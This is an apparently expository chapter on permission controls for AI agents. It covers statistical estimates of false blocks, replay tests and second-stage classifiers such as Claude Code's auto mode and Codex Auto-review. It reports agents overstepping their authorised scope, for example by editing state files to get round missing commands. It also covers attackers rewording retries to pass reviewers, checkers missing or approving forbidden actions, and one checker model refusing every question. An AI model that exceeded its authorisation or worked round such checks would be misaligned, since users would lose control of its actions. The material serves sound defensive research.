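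Mistaken requests inflate the estimate, because many of them occur only once. If a reviewer found that 40 of the 150 request types seen only once were the agent's errors, the estimate for legitimate requests would fall to 110 out of 9,960, or 1.1%.

### What a minimum count adds

Now suppose the company keeps only types that appear at least three times. A request that you leave out then passes only if at least three of the remaining requests share its type. Requests fail if their type appeared once, twice or three times in the full log. There are 150 requests of the first kind, 120 of the second (60 types, twice each) and 105 of the third (35 types, three times each):

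$$\frac{150 + 120 + 105}{10{,}000} = 3.75\%.$$

The general formula in McAllester and Schapire gives the same three numbers. It estimates the total probability of all types seen $k$ times as about $(k+1)K_{k+1}/n$, where $K_{k+1}$ is the number of types seen $k+1$ times.

| Times a type appeared in the log | Number of types | Expected future requests per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Unknown | 150 |
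| Once | 150 | 120 |
| Twice | 60 | 105 |

The filter removes 2.7% of the requests in the log, but that figure leaves out request types that have not yet appeared. The 210 discarded types should make up slightly less of future requests, 2.25%, and new types add another 1.5%.

Based on the table, a reviewer would restore more work per decision by starting with the 60 types seen twice. Each should come up about 1.75 times in the next 10,000 requests, compared with 0.8 times for a type seen once. If the reviewer approved all 210 types seen once or twice, the block rate would fall from 3.75% to 1.5%. Lowering it further requires information from outside the log.

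### From blocked requests to blocked tasks

A block rate of 1.5% may sound small, but people notice unfinished tasks more than blocked requests. If a task needs eight requests and the envelope blocks each with independent probability $b$, the share of tasks with at least one block is

$$1-(1-b)^8.$$

For $b = 1.5\%$, this is 11.4% of tasks. The minimum count of three raises $b$ to 3.75% and the share to 26.3%.

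In practice, unusual requests tend to occur together. The finance agent's 10,000 requests make up 1,250 tasks. 150 blocked requests would affect 150 tasks (12%) if each fell in a different task, but only about 19 (1.5%) if they filled whole tasks. With the minimum count, the range is 3.75% to 30%. The formula for independent requests gives a result near the top of each range, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

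Suppose each affected task contains five unfamiliar requests. The envelope then interrupts 30 tasks, or 2.4%, instead of 11.4%. However, approving the first blocked request doesn't let the agent finish the task, because four more will follow.

Clustering also distorts the Good-Turing estimate itself. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* warns that even its weak sampling assumption can fail when the animals in a survey "run in herds or flocks or swarms". *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) makes a similar point about language, where a word's probability depends strongly on the words before it. If the finance agent calls the restore tool six times while recovering one backup, the log contains six requests of that type. The type is then not counted as seen only once, and it passes the minimum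 count of three, although the log holds only one example of the task.

A company can correct for this by leaving out whole tasks. It counts the tasks that contain at least one request type found in no other task, and divides by the total number of tasks, 1,250. If there were 60 such tasks, the estimated share of blocked tasks would be 4.8%. Requests within a task can depend on each other in any way, but the tasks still have to be roughly independent. Any minimum count for a request type should likewise be based on the number of tasks in which it appears.

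### Why longer windows help less and less

Recording for longer lowers the missing mass, but often slowly. In many collections, such as the words of a language, a few types are very common and a long tail of types is very rare. A power law describes such a tail. The number of types with probability above $x$ grows roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$ as $x$ decreases. The index $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a heavier tail.

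It follows, as Ben-Hamou and colleagues set out, that both the number of distinct types and the number seen once in a log of $n$ requests grow as $n^{\alpha}$. The missing mass, estimated as the number seen once divided by $n$, therefore shrinks only as $n^{\alpha-1}$, so doubling the window multiplies it by $2^{\alpha-1}$. The index $\alpha$ is easy to estimate because it is approximately the share of types that appear once. For the finance agent, that is 150 out of 400, or 0.375, so each doubling multiplies the missing mass by about 0.65.

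| Observation window | Types in the envelope | Missing mass | Tasks blocked, if requests are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 400 | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| 180 days | 519 | 0.97% | 7.5% |
| 360 days | 673 | 0.63% | 4.9% |
| 720 days | 872 | 0.41% | 3.2% |

The first 90 extra days reduce the missing mass by 0.53 percentage points, while the last 360 reduce it by 0.22. To cut it to 0.15%, a tenth of its original level, the company would need a window 40 times as long as the original, or almost ten years. With an index of 0.7, each doubling of the window would remove less than a fifth of the missing mass.

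Meanwhile the envelope keeps growing. After 720 days it would allow more than twice as many types as after 90, and a hijacked agent could use all of them.

These projections are rough. A power law with an index of 0.375 implies that about 47 types appear twice and 25 appear three times, but the log has 60 and 35. A company can make the same comparison with its own log before relying on the formula.

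Cloud audit data show similar growth. In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) studied a software company's use of Amazon's cloud services. The average active user performed 66 distinct actions in the first month and 168 over 16 months. Users had performed 13.5 times as many actions in total by then, which gives an index of about 0.36. This is only a rough estimate, because the company had 17 active users in the first month and 38 over the whole period, and some people's jobs may have changed.

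### Seasonal work

All these estimates assume that future requests will come from the same distribution as the logged ones, but requests can vary with the time of year. *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, which covers tightening policies in Amazon's cloud, uses 90 days of logged requests as its example. A job that runs on one day a year has a 90/365 chance, about 25%, of falling in a 90-day window that starts on a random date. If a company has already chosen to log requests from April to June, the window won't include an accounting close in January.

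Yearly jobs have little effect on the accuracy of the Good-Turing estimate if they are spread evenly over the year. A 90-day log then contains about a quarter of them, each once, and about as many different ones run in the next 90 days. The estimate is roughly right because it uses the number of jobs seen once to predict how many new ones will appear.

The estimate fails when yearly jobs bunch together, as they do in accounting. The finance agent makes about 3,333 requests in an ordinary month, of which the envelope would block 50, or 1.5%. If the year-end close adds 200 requests in January, all of types that never occur in spring, the envelope would block 250 out of 3,533, or 7.1%, nearly five times the estimate. This increase can't be predicted from the spring log, which contains nothing connected with the close.

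A minimum count makes the problem worse. In 90 days of logs, a quarterly tax return will usually appear once, and a month-end reconciliation two or three times. If the company discarded request types that appear fewer than three times, it would lose the ones the tax return needs and might lose the ones the reconciliation needs, unless the agent repeats the same request within one job. The company would need about three years of logs to see a yearly job three times.

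Shorter cycles also matter. The patent *Assigning privileges in an access control system* (Sanders and Yue, 2022) reports that people may use significantly different permissions on weekdays and at weekends, and proposes learning separate rules for each. One method takes a fixed window and drops the days that don't match, so a ten-day window supplies only two to four weekend days. The other goes back until it has ten matching days, which takes about five weeks for weekends. For a yearly close, the second method would have to go back a full year for every example, and the older examples might describe procedures the company no longer follows.

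Using the calendar directly is often simpler. The finance department knows when it closes the books and files its returns, so it can list the permissions these jobs need or have the agent rehearse the jobs during the observation window. The calendar won't help with rare unscheduled work, such as recovering from a backup, but a company can rehearse that too.

The distribution of requests can also change while the work stays the same. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may reach the same goal by paths that use different resources and services, and that permission for one path might not cover another. If a company moves its finance agent to a new model, the agent may start to look up suppliers with a search tool instead of a database query. Even a long log of the old model's requests is then a poor guide to what the new model will request.

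### Testing the rules on later logs

To test how well rules fit changing work, one can learn them from one period's log and replay the next period's log against them. Sanders and Yue did this with 4.7 million audit events that 38 people generated over 16 months from March 2017, at a company that used 77 Amazon services. The log is unusually suitable because the company's policy allowed everything, so no earlier restriction had kept people from making requests they needed.

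Their algorithm finds combinations of attributes that often occur together, such as a user, a service and an action, and turns each into a candidate rule. A candidate scores well if it covers many logged events and grants few privileges that nobody used, and a weight sets the balance between the two. The algorithm adds the best candidate to the policy, sets aside the events it covers and repeats with the rest until the rules cover every logged event.

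Sanders and Yue then scored the policy on the period that immediately followed, using two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{events the policy allows}}{\text{all events in the later period}}, \qquad \text{over-privilege} = \frac{\text{unused privileges the policy grants}}{\text{all unused privileges}}.$$

A privilege here is one valid combination of attribute values, and it counts as unused if nobody exercised it in the later period. Under-privilege is the false-block rate. Sanders and Yue call each false block a false negative, while Anthropic calls it a false positive.

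The evaluation tested the policy on the period after the learning data instead of using the common random split. If an employee changes jobs in June, a random split puts some of the June requests in the learning set, and the policy appears to have predicted the change. Testing on the later period shows what would have happened if the company had enforced the policy at the time.

For each window length, varying the weight produced policies from strict to loose. Plotting their coverage against their over-privilege gave a curve, and the area under it is the average coverage over all levels of over-privilege.

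| Observation window | Average coverage | Average false-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 99.63% | 0.37% |
| 15 days | 99.85% | 0.15% |
| 30 days | 99.93% | 0.07% |
| 45 days | 99.91% | 0.09% |
| 60 days | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Lengthening the window from 7 to 30 days removed most of the false blocks. Beyond 30 days the score fell slightly, but the differences are too small to show that longer windows do harm. Longer windows generally raised both coverage and over-privilege, because the algorithm had more past privileges to grant. The averages also include very loose policies that no company would adopt, so they overstate how well the method would work in practice. For a company that wants a strict policy, coverage at the level of over-privilege it will accept is a more useful measure.

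Rule breadth had a larger effect. Sanders and Yue varied how common a combination had to be before it could become a rule. Average coverage was 99.96% when the threshold was 5% of the remaining events and 96.40% when it was 30%. At the higher threshold, the algorithm had only a few broad rules to choose from and had to grant more unused privileges to reach the same coverage. Unlike the finance agent's minimum count, this threshold keeps rare events in the policy because the algorithm continues until it has covered every logged event, but the rules that admit them may be broad.

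They also compared their method with a simpler one from *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018), which, like a basic learned envelope, builds a policy directly from the permissions used in the window. With windows of 3 to 120 days, the simpler method had an area under the curve of 0.927, against 0.997 for the rules based on attributes. For this company, better generalisation helped more than a window four times as long. With 30 days of data, the attribute rules could allow more of the later events than the simple policy did with 120 days. They could also be stricter than the simple policy was with only 3 days.

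However, the scores are a poor measure of how much rare work a policy blocks. Coverage counts every event, so an action performed a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of one performed once. In the last month, the average user performed 9,664 actions of 63 kinds. If a policy blocked ten of those kinds, each used once, its coverage would still be 99.9%, but the user would lose 16% of the kinds of action the job required.

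The over-privilege score has a related weakness, because it counts a privilege that nobody used in the later period as an error even if somebody will need it at the end of the year. A policy that rightly allows the year-end close therefore scores worse in spring than one that forbids it. Most of the tests involved 510 million possible combinations, so a policy with an over-privilege rate of 5% would still grant about 25 million that nobody used. Like Xu and Stoller's formula, the score gives all of these equal weight.

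Sanders and Yue excluded automated accounts from their study because these behaved so consistently that accurate rules were easy to derive from the log. An agent that follows a fixed procedure might be just as predictable. But a general-purpose agent has no fixed program, so it may behave more like the human users they studied.

Replaying later logs should nevertheless be the standard test for a learned envelope. The company picks a cut-off date, learns the rules from requests made before it, and then replays the later requests without changing the rules. Somebody then reviews the requests that the rules would have blocked to see which were legitimate, since blocking a mistaken or hostile request isn't an error. The company should report the false-block rate separately for requests, request types and tasks, and repeat the test with several cut-off dates. At least one test period should include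 the year-end.

Comparing the replay with the Good-Turing estimate is also useful. If the estimate is 1.5% and the replay blocks 1.6% of legitimate requests, the work has probably changed little. If the replay blocks 5%, seasonal work, a change in the business or a new model is a more likely cause than bad luck in the original log, and a somewhat longer window may not help.

A replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to a block. The agent might have found a permitted way to get the same result, in which case the replay overstates the harm, or it might have repeated the request 20 times. The log must also come from a period with few restrictions. If earlier rules blocked refunds, the agent may have stopped trying to issue them, and a replay would then suggest that it never needed to.

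### What small tests can show

Abaev and colleagues counted 8 blocks in 80 benign runs of AgentGuardian. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 18.8% for the true block rate, close to the approximate interval of 5% to 19%. In a test of 80 runs, there would be a 2.5% chance of 8 or more blocks if the true rate were 4.4%, and the same chance of 8 or fewer if it were 18.8%.

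The separate results for the two applications are even less certain. Five blocks in 40 runs gives an interval of about 4% to 27%, and three in 40 gives about 2% to 20%. These intervals overlap so much that the test can't show which application has the higher rate of false blocks.

AgentGuardian's overall 10% rate is per run, so it is comparable to the finance agent's 11.4% of tasks, not its 1.5% of requests. If a run had eight independent calls, 10% per run would correspond to about 1.3% per call.

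A test with no false blocks leaves room for doubt too. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no blocks in 40 independent runs is $(1-p)^{40}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%,$$

so zero blocks in 40 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 7% at the one-sided 95% level. The upper end of a two-sided interval is 8.8%. To show that fewer than 1% of runs will be blocked, a company would need 299 runs without a single block. For 0.1% it would need about 3,000.

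Confidence intervals account only for chance variation in which runs were sampled. They apply to future work only if the test runs resemble it, and AgentGuardian's test runs included nothing like a year-end close. Even a representative test of 40 runs would probably miss a task that makes up 1% of the work.

A larger test can have the same problem. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm on a mobile base and placed a layer of permission checks between the agent and the robot. In 1,000 trials, the checks rejected none of the 493 legitimate actions and stopped 490 of the 507 unauthorised ones. If the legitimate actions were a random sample, zero rejections would imply a false-block rate below 0.6%.

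But the simulation made false rejections very unlikely. The checks used structured information about each action, such as its declared permissions, risk level and intended environment, and the same kind of information determined whether the action was authorised. Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of false rejections to the simulation's "well-separated policy boundary" and expect some in real deployments, where the boundary is less clear. The five simpler systems they tested for comparison, including one with no checks, also had no false rejections, so this measure didn't distinguish between any of the systems.

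The simulation also had no rare kinds of task, because each trial drew one of six robot skills and one of four environments with equal probability. That gives 24 combinations, with an average of about 20 legitimate trials each. The rules came from a prepared policy, not from a log that might be missing some skills. Qin and colleagues recommend that operators of real systems track rejected but legitimate requests by skill and environment. For the finance agent, this would mean counting them separately for each kind of task, so that thousands of successful invoice checks don't hide a blocked year-end close.

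## Giving blocked requests an automated second check

A learned envelope treats all unfamiliar requests alike, but the system around it doesn't have to refuse them all. It can send them to a second, slower check that uses information the envelope doesn't, such as the user's instructions or the effects of a command. How strict that check should be depends on how many of the blocked requests are harmful.

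### How many blocked requests are hostile

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the finance agent's requests is hostile, and 90% of hostile requests fall outside its envelope. The envelope also blocks 1.5% of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it would then block 90 of the 100 hostile ones and about 15,000 legitimate ones:

$$\Pr(\text{hostile} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.015} \approx 0.6\%.$$

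A hostile request is 60 times as likely as a legitimate one to fall outside the envelope, but falling outside it only raises the probability that a request is hostile from 0.01% to 0.6%. If the company also discards rare request types, so that the envelope blocks 3.75% of legitimate requests, the probability that a blocked request is hostile falls to 0.24%.

The share of blocked requests that are hostile depends heavily on how common hostile requests are overall, which is hard to measure because they are rare. For an agent that reads untrusted web pages all day, perhaps 1 in 1,000 requests might be hostile, and 5.7% of blocked requests would then be hostile. If the rate were 1 in 100, the share would be 38%.

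Mistaken requests are probably more common than hostile ones, and the second check also has to catch those that would do harm.

### When to refuse, allow or review

The system can refuse a blocked request, allow it anyway or send it for review. Let $p$ be the probability that the request would do harm, $H$ the size of that harm, and $V$ the value of the work lost if the system refuses a legitimate request. A review costs $c$. The reviewer wrongly blocks a share $a$ of legitimate requests and misses a share $m$ of harmful ones. The expected costs are

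$$\begin{aligned}
\text{refuse:} &\quad (1-p)\,V\\
\text{allow:} &\quad p\,H\\
\text{review:} &\quad c + (1-p)\,a\,V + p\,m\,H
\end{aligned}$$

and the company should choose the smallest. Take a reviewer that costs 0.02 francs per request, wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests and misses 20% of harmful ones, and let $p$ be 0.6%. The finance agent makes two requests outside its envelope. One moves some invoices to a new folder, which somebody can easily undo. The other is the payment of 18,400 Swiss francs to an unfamiliar account, which the company probably can't recover.

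| In francs | Moving the invoices | Making the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the request is bad ($H$) | 50 | 18,400 |
| Work lost if a good request fails ($V$) | 20 | 200 |
| Expected cost of refusing | 19.88 | 198.80 |
| Expected cost of allowing | **0.30** | 110.40 |
| Expected cost of reviewing | 1.07 | **32.04** |

The system should allow the invoice move without review. Review would cost more, almost entirely because the reviewer would wrongly block 5% of legitimate moves. Review is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds about 2.5%. For the payment, review is the cheapest choice when $p$ is between about 0.07% and 4.9%.

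The 0.6% figure is an average over all blocked requests. The true probability for the payment may well be higher, because attackers have more to gain from a payment than from reorganized folders. If it is above 4.9%, the company should refuse the payment or find a reviewer that misses fewer attacks. The company should also measure the reviewer's error rates on requests that the envelope has blocked, because rates measured on ordinary requests can be far too low.

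### Claude Code's two-stage check

Auto mode in Claude Code is the most fully documented system of this kind. According to Anthropic's documentation, it first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, which settle most of the requests they match. Read-only actions and file edits in the working directory then go ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected files. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to the classifier. The classifier therefore gives a second check to requests that an allowlist doesn't cover, and a company could add a similar check for requests that fall outside a learned envelope.

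The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word answer. If it flags the action, it reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the two prompts, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

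Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks on real calls | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 810 of the 850 legitimate calls that the first had flagged, but it let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate probably comes from 9 misses in 52 actions. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, so the miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate.

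In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

If dangerous calls are rare, most blocks will be false alarms even at a false-block rate of 0.4%. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 calls, the classifier would block about 40 legitimate ones and have an 83% chance of blocking the dangerous one, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. A session with 200 calls would also have a 55% chance of at least one false block if errors were independent.

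At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial. This figure combines correct and false denials, so it can't show that auto mode stops the actions it should or that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks, though Anthropic takes it as evidence of both.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In tests with attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic published no new false-block rate alongside these results, so it is unclear whether the classifier now blocks more legitimate work.

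### What a denied agent does next

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code sends the agent the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer method and not try to get around the block. Anthropic argues that this makes false blocks tolerable, because each one usually leads to a single retry instead of ending the session.

OpenAI's Codex does much the same with Auto-review, in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its use inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

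A retry can help with some rare legitimate work, but not when the blocked action is the only way to do the job. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a folder might be able to rename it instead, but the finance agent can't recover a backup without the restore tool or pay a supplier without making a payment.

Retries also give a harmful request more chances to get through. If a reviewer misses 20% of harmful requests and its errors are independent, an attacker who can try three times succeeds about 49% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since the reviewer will probably judge similar requests alike. But an attacker can reword the request between attempts.

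Both products therefore limit the number of denials. In an interactive session, Claude Code pauses auto mode after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total and asks the user about further actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change these thresholds. OpenAI says Codex stops its current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

If the agent runs overnight, nobody may be there to ask. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run when it reached either limit. Under the current rules, it still refuses the action but lets the agent keep working, so a false block doesn't stop the rest of the job. But the finance agent could now finish most of the year-end close and leave out one blocked entry, which is harder to notice than a stopped run. An operator who uses this setting needs a list of the denied requests at the end of the run.

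A user who is present can overrule a denial, but only within narrow limits. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer sees that approval but may still refuse. In Claude Code, a user's message can clear many blocks if it names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. Some blocks remain whatever the user writes. The classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the organisation, for example, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

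### Why a stress test found far more false blocks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left unclear what the agent was authorised to do. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job for a certain ticket when other people had jobs with similar names. The other tasks involved deleting code branches, restarting services and removing stored files. A language model labelled each action, counting it as safe if it affected only things the user had authorised. A person agreed with the model's labels on 44 of 50 actions.

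Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 safe actions, or 19.8%, about fifty times the rate that Anthropic had reported. It also missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%. The false-block rate depends strongly on which actions go into it:

| Actions included | Safe actions blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| All actions that change something | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| Only those the classifier reviewed | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
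| Actions in low-impact environments | 6 of 65 | 9.2% |
| Actions in high-impact environments | 16 of 46 | 34.8% |
| Service restarts | 13 of 40 | 32.5% |
| Anthropic's 10,000 real calls | About 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% |

The first two rows count the same 22 blocks, but only one includes the 42 safe file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier and so can't be falsely blocked. The rate without those edits shows how often the classifier is wrong about the safe actions it reviews, and the rate with them shows how often users have a safe action blocked. Similarly, the 7 denials in the Codex example are 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions.

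Small counting choices also affect the false-block rate. Ji and colleagues report a rate of 29.5% for service restarts, dividing the 13 false blocks by all 44 actions, including 4 unsafe ones. Dividing by the 40 safe actions gives 32.5%. The agent also retried blocked restarts one at a time, so a single disputed request could add several false blocks to the count.

The mix of tasks explains most of the remaining gap. Anthropic sampled ordinary calls by its employees, most of them presumably routine, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The same classifier could produce both results. If 1.25% of Anthropic's calls had been as hard as the reviewed actions in the stress test, and the classifier had made no errors on the rest, its overall false-block rate would have been 0.4%.

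A company with a learned envelope should expect a rate closer to the stress test's, because the envelope already allows the routine requests and the second check sees only unusual ones. Suppose an agent doing the year-end close sends 200 legitimate requests to a classifier that wrongly blocks 31.9% of them, independently of each other. On average, the agent would reach three denials in a row after about 44 requests and 20 in total after about 63, so it would hit Claude Code's limits well before finishing the close.

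File edits that never reached the classifier also contributed to the high miss rate, accounting for 51 of the 115 unsafe actions that auto mode let through. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or removing a stored object, it sometimes edited the file that recorded the system's state. A learned envelope would have the same gap if it allowed every edit in a folder where some files control live systems.

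### Telling the checker what the user has authorised

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that most errors in the stress test occurred because the checkers hadn't been given the limits they were meant to enforce. The researchers ran the test's 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code. With the original requests, the three checkers missed 54% to 93% of actions outside the authorised scope and blocked 10% to 37% of authorised ones. None blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

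Of the 143 actions outside the scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, the user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets when the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files. Information about who owns each file doesn't help the checker unless it also has the rule about ownership.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits. One such sentence allowed the agent to delete files only if they were in the development area, belonged to a user called alex and were part of the authentication software. The same checkers judged the same recorded actions again:

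| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas a stricter threshold would have reduced one and increased the other. The drop in Codex's false-block rate could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$), but the other changes are too large for that.

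More capable models didn't have the same effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a stronger checker and no scope statement. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Code's usual checker, it refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage questions. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

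Adding tool outputs helped the checkers only when they also had a scope statement setting out the rules. Yang and colleagues compared ten model settings using one common procedure. Without a scope statement, the checkers missed 58% of forbidden actions, and adding tool outputs raised this to 62%. With the statement alone they missed 9%, and with both they missed 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker needs an earlier tool output to determine whose job it is. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, so it loses some of this benefit.

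The checker may not follow even a clear statement. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them. In nearly all of these cases, it mentioned in its explanation that the action was small or reversible. Those approvals might be sensible exceptions under the decision rule above, but they aren't what the user asked for.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

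These results are close to a best case because Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key, which made them always complete and correct. Someone at the finance agent's company would have to write that the agent may close last year's books and post adjustments to certain accounts, but may not make payments. If that person forgot to include foreign-currency adjustments, the checker might block them with more confidence than before.

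### Writing clearer standing rules

A company can also state limits once, as rules for every task. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested whether the wording of such rules matters. The checkers were mostly decision models, which return a probability for each question without generating text. They judged 2,643 synthetic tool calls against 28 rules, such as one about permanently deleting data. Each rule had only a one-sentence definition in one condition, while the other condition added examples of what the rule did and didn't cover.

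One leading model, Jev 1.14, missed 10.7% of the hazards in the test set when its rules contained only definitions, and 1.8% when they also included examples and counterexamples. The share of harmless actions it would have interrupted fell from 30.6% (77 of 252) to 4.8% (12 of 252). All 23 models tested in both conditions detected more hazards with the longer rules, and 22 of them interrupted fewer harmless actions.

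The interruptions were so common at first because each action had to pass 23 rules. Jev's false-positive rate was only 2.49% per rule, but 23 such rules would interrupt 44% of harmless actions if their errors were independent. The actual figure was lower, presumably because several rules often flagged the same action. A company that adds rules to its second check should therefore count the actions the check interrupts, not just the errors of each rule.

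The models seem to have learned where the boundary was rather than which words to look for. When Beno replaced the specific commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, the ten strongest models detected almost as many hazards as before. This is encouraging for rare requests. For example, a rule against overwriting production data could include a recovery from the company's own backup as a counterexample, even if the log contains no such recovery.

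On 16 new scenarios, Jev's misses fell from 15.4% to 4.4%, and its interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions. The test data are still synthetic, though. One language model wrote the cases and another labelled them, which may have made them tidier than real work. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company developing a product based on these rules.

### Running the command before deciding

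Clear rules are of little use if the checker can't tell what a command will do. For example, `make clean && make` usually removes old build files and rebuilds a program, but a project file determines what "clean" deletes. It might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each shell command before approving it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there without network access and holds back the output. It records which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords and whether it tried to connect to another computer. A language model compares this report with the user's task. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

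The main test used 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin. Both versions had the same request, files and command, but in the dangerous one, the tool the command ran also destroyed a protected file. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1 of the 102 twins (1.0%). Without the report of effects, the same language model blocked 61.8% of the twins. It blocked just as many when it had to predict the effects from the command and the files involved, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the uncertainty that remained after a prediction.

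Caper didn't block the command in 15.7% of dangerous tasks, partly because the agent sometimes avoided the harmful command by itself. With Caper, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval and 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the twins, but it was unlikely to distinguish them well from the dangerous tasks, because the difference lay in code that it often didn't see.

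For the finance agent, the approach suits work on local files and test databases. A trial run of the year-end close could show that the agent had changed only the expected accounts, even if its requests looked unusual. The approach would add little delay. Caper's approval step took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

Rollback can't undo a payment or an email. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, Caper restores only the sandbox's files, which is why it cuts off the network during the trial. The agent could prepare the payment as a draft for the company to check, but making the payment would still need approval beforehand.

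Having a separate checker decide before changes become permanent also worked better than asking the agent to correct itself. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent a summary of what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. In Wu and colleagues' tests on dangerous tasks, 35.3% of YoloFS runs still ended in harm. The agent didn't undo anything in 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

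A sandbox can also make many reviews unnecessary. Codex can edit files and run commands inside its sandbox without review. The sandbox reduces the harm $H$ enough to make allowing an unfamiliar action the best choice under the decision rule. OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews of harmless actions to adjust the sandbox's boundary before they loosen the reviewer's policy, for example by adding a folder the agent regularly needs. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected internet addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

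### How one setting can block a third of legitimate actions

The same system can have very different error rates depending on its settings. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that passes each action through fixed rules, then a text classifier, then a language model and, in a few cases, a person. Fokou tested it on 280 attacks and 50 ordinary actions, such as installing a software package or sending an email.

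| Setting | Legitimate actions blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 of 50 | 277 of 280 (98.9%) |
| Maximum security | 18 of 50 (36%) | 280 of 280 (100%) |

By default, seven kinds of action, including writing files, sending emails and making web requests, skip the text classifier and go straight to the language model. Under maximum security, the classifier checks these too. Its developers trained it to recognise malicious instructions in text, not harmful actions, and it wrongly flagged 14 of the 50 legitimate actions with a reported confidence of 1.00. The language model blocked the other four. Fokou attributes those four blocks to variation between runs, so they might have occurred under the default setting too.

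The default setting may look better here than it would in use. Zero blocks in 50 actions is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 6%, and the 50 actions were typical development work. Fokou also added rules after early tests revealed gaps, so the final attack results partly measure how well those fixes worked.

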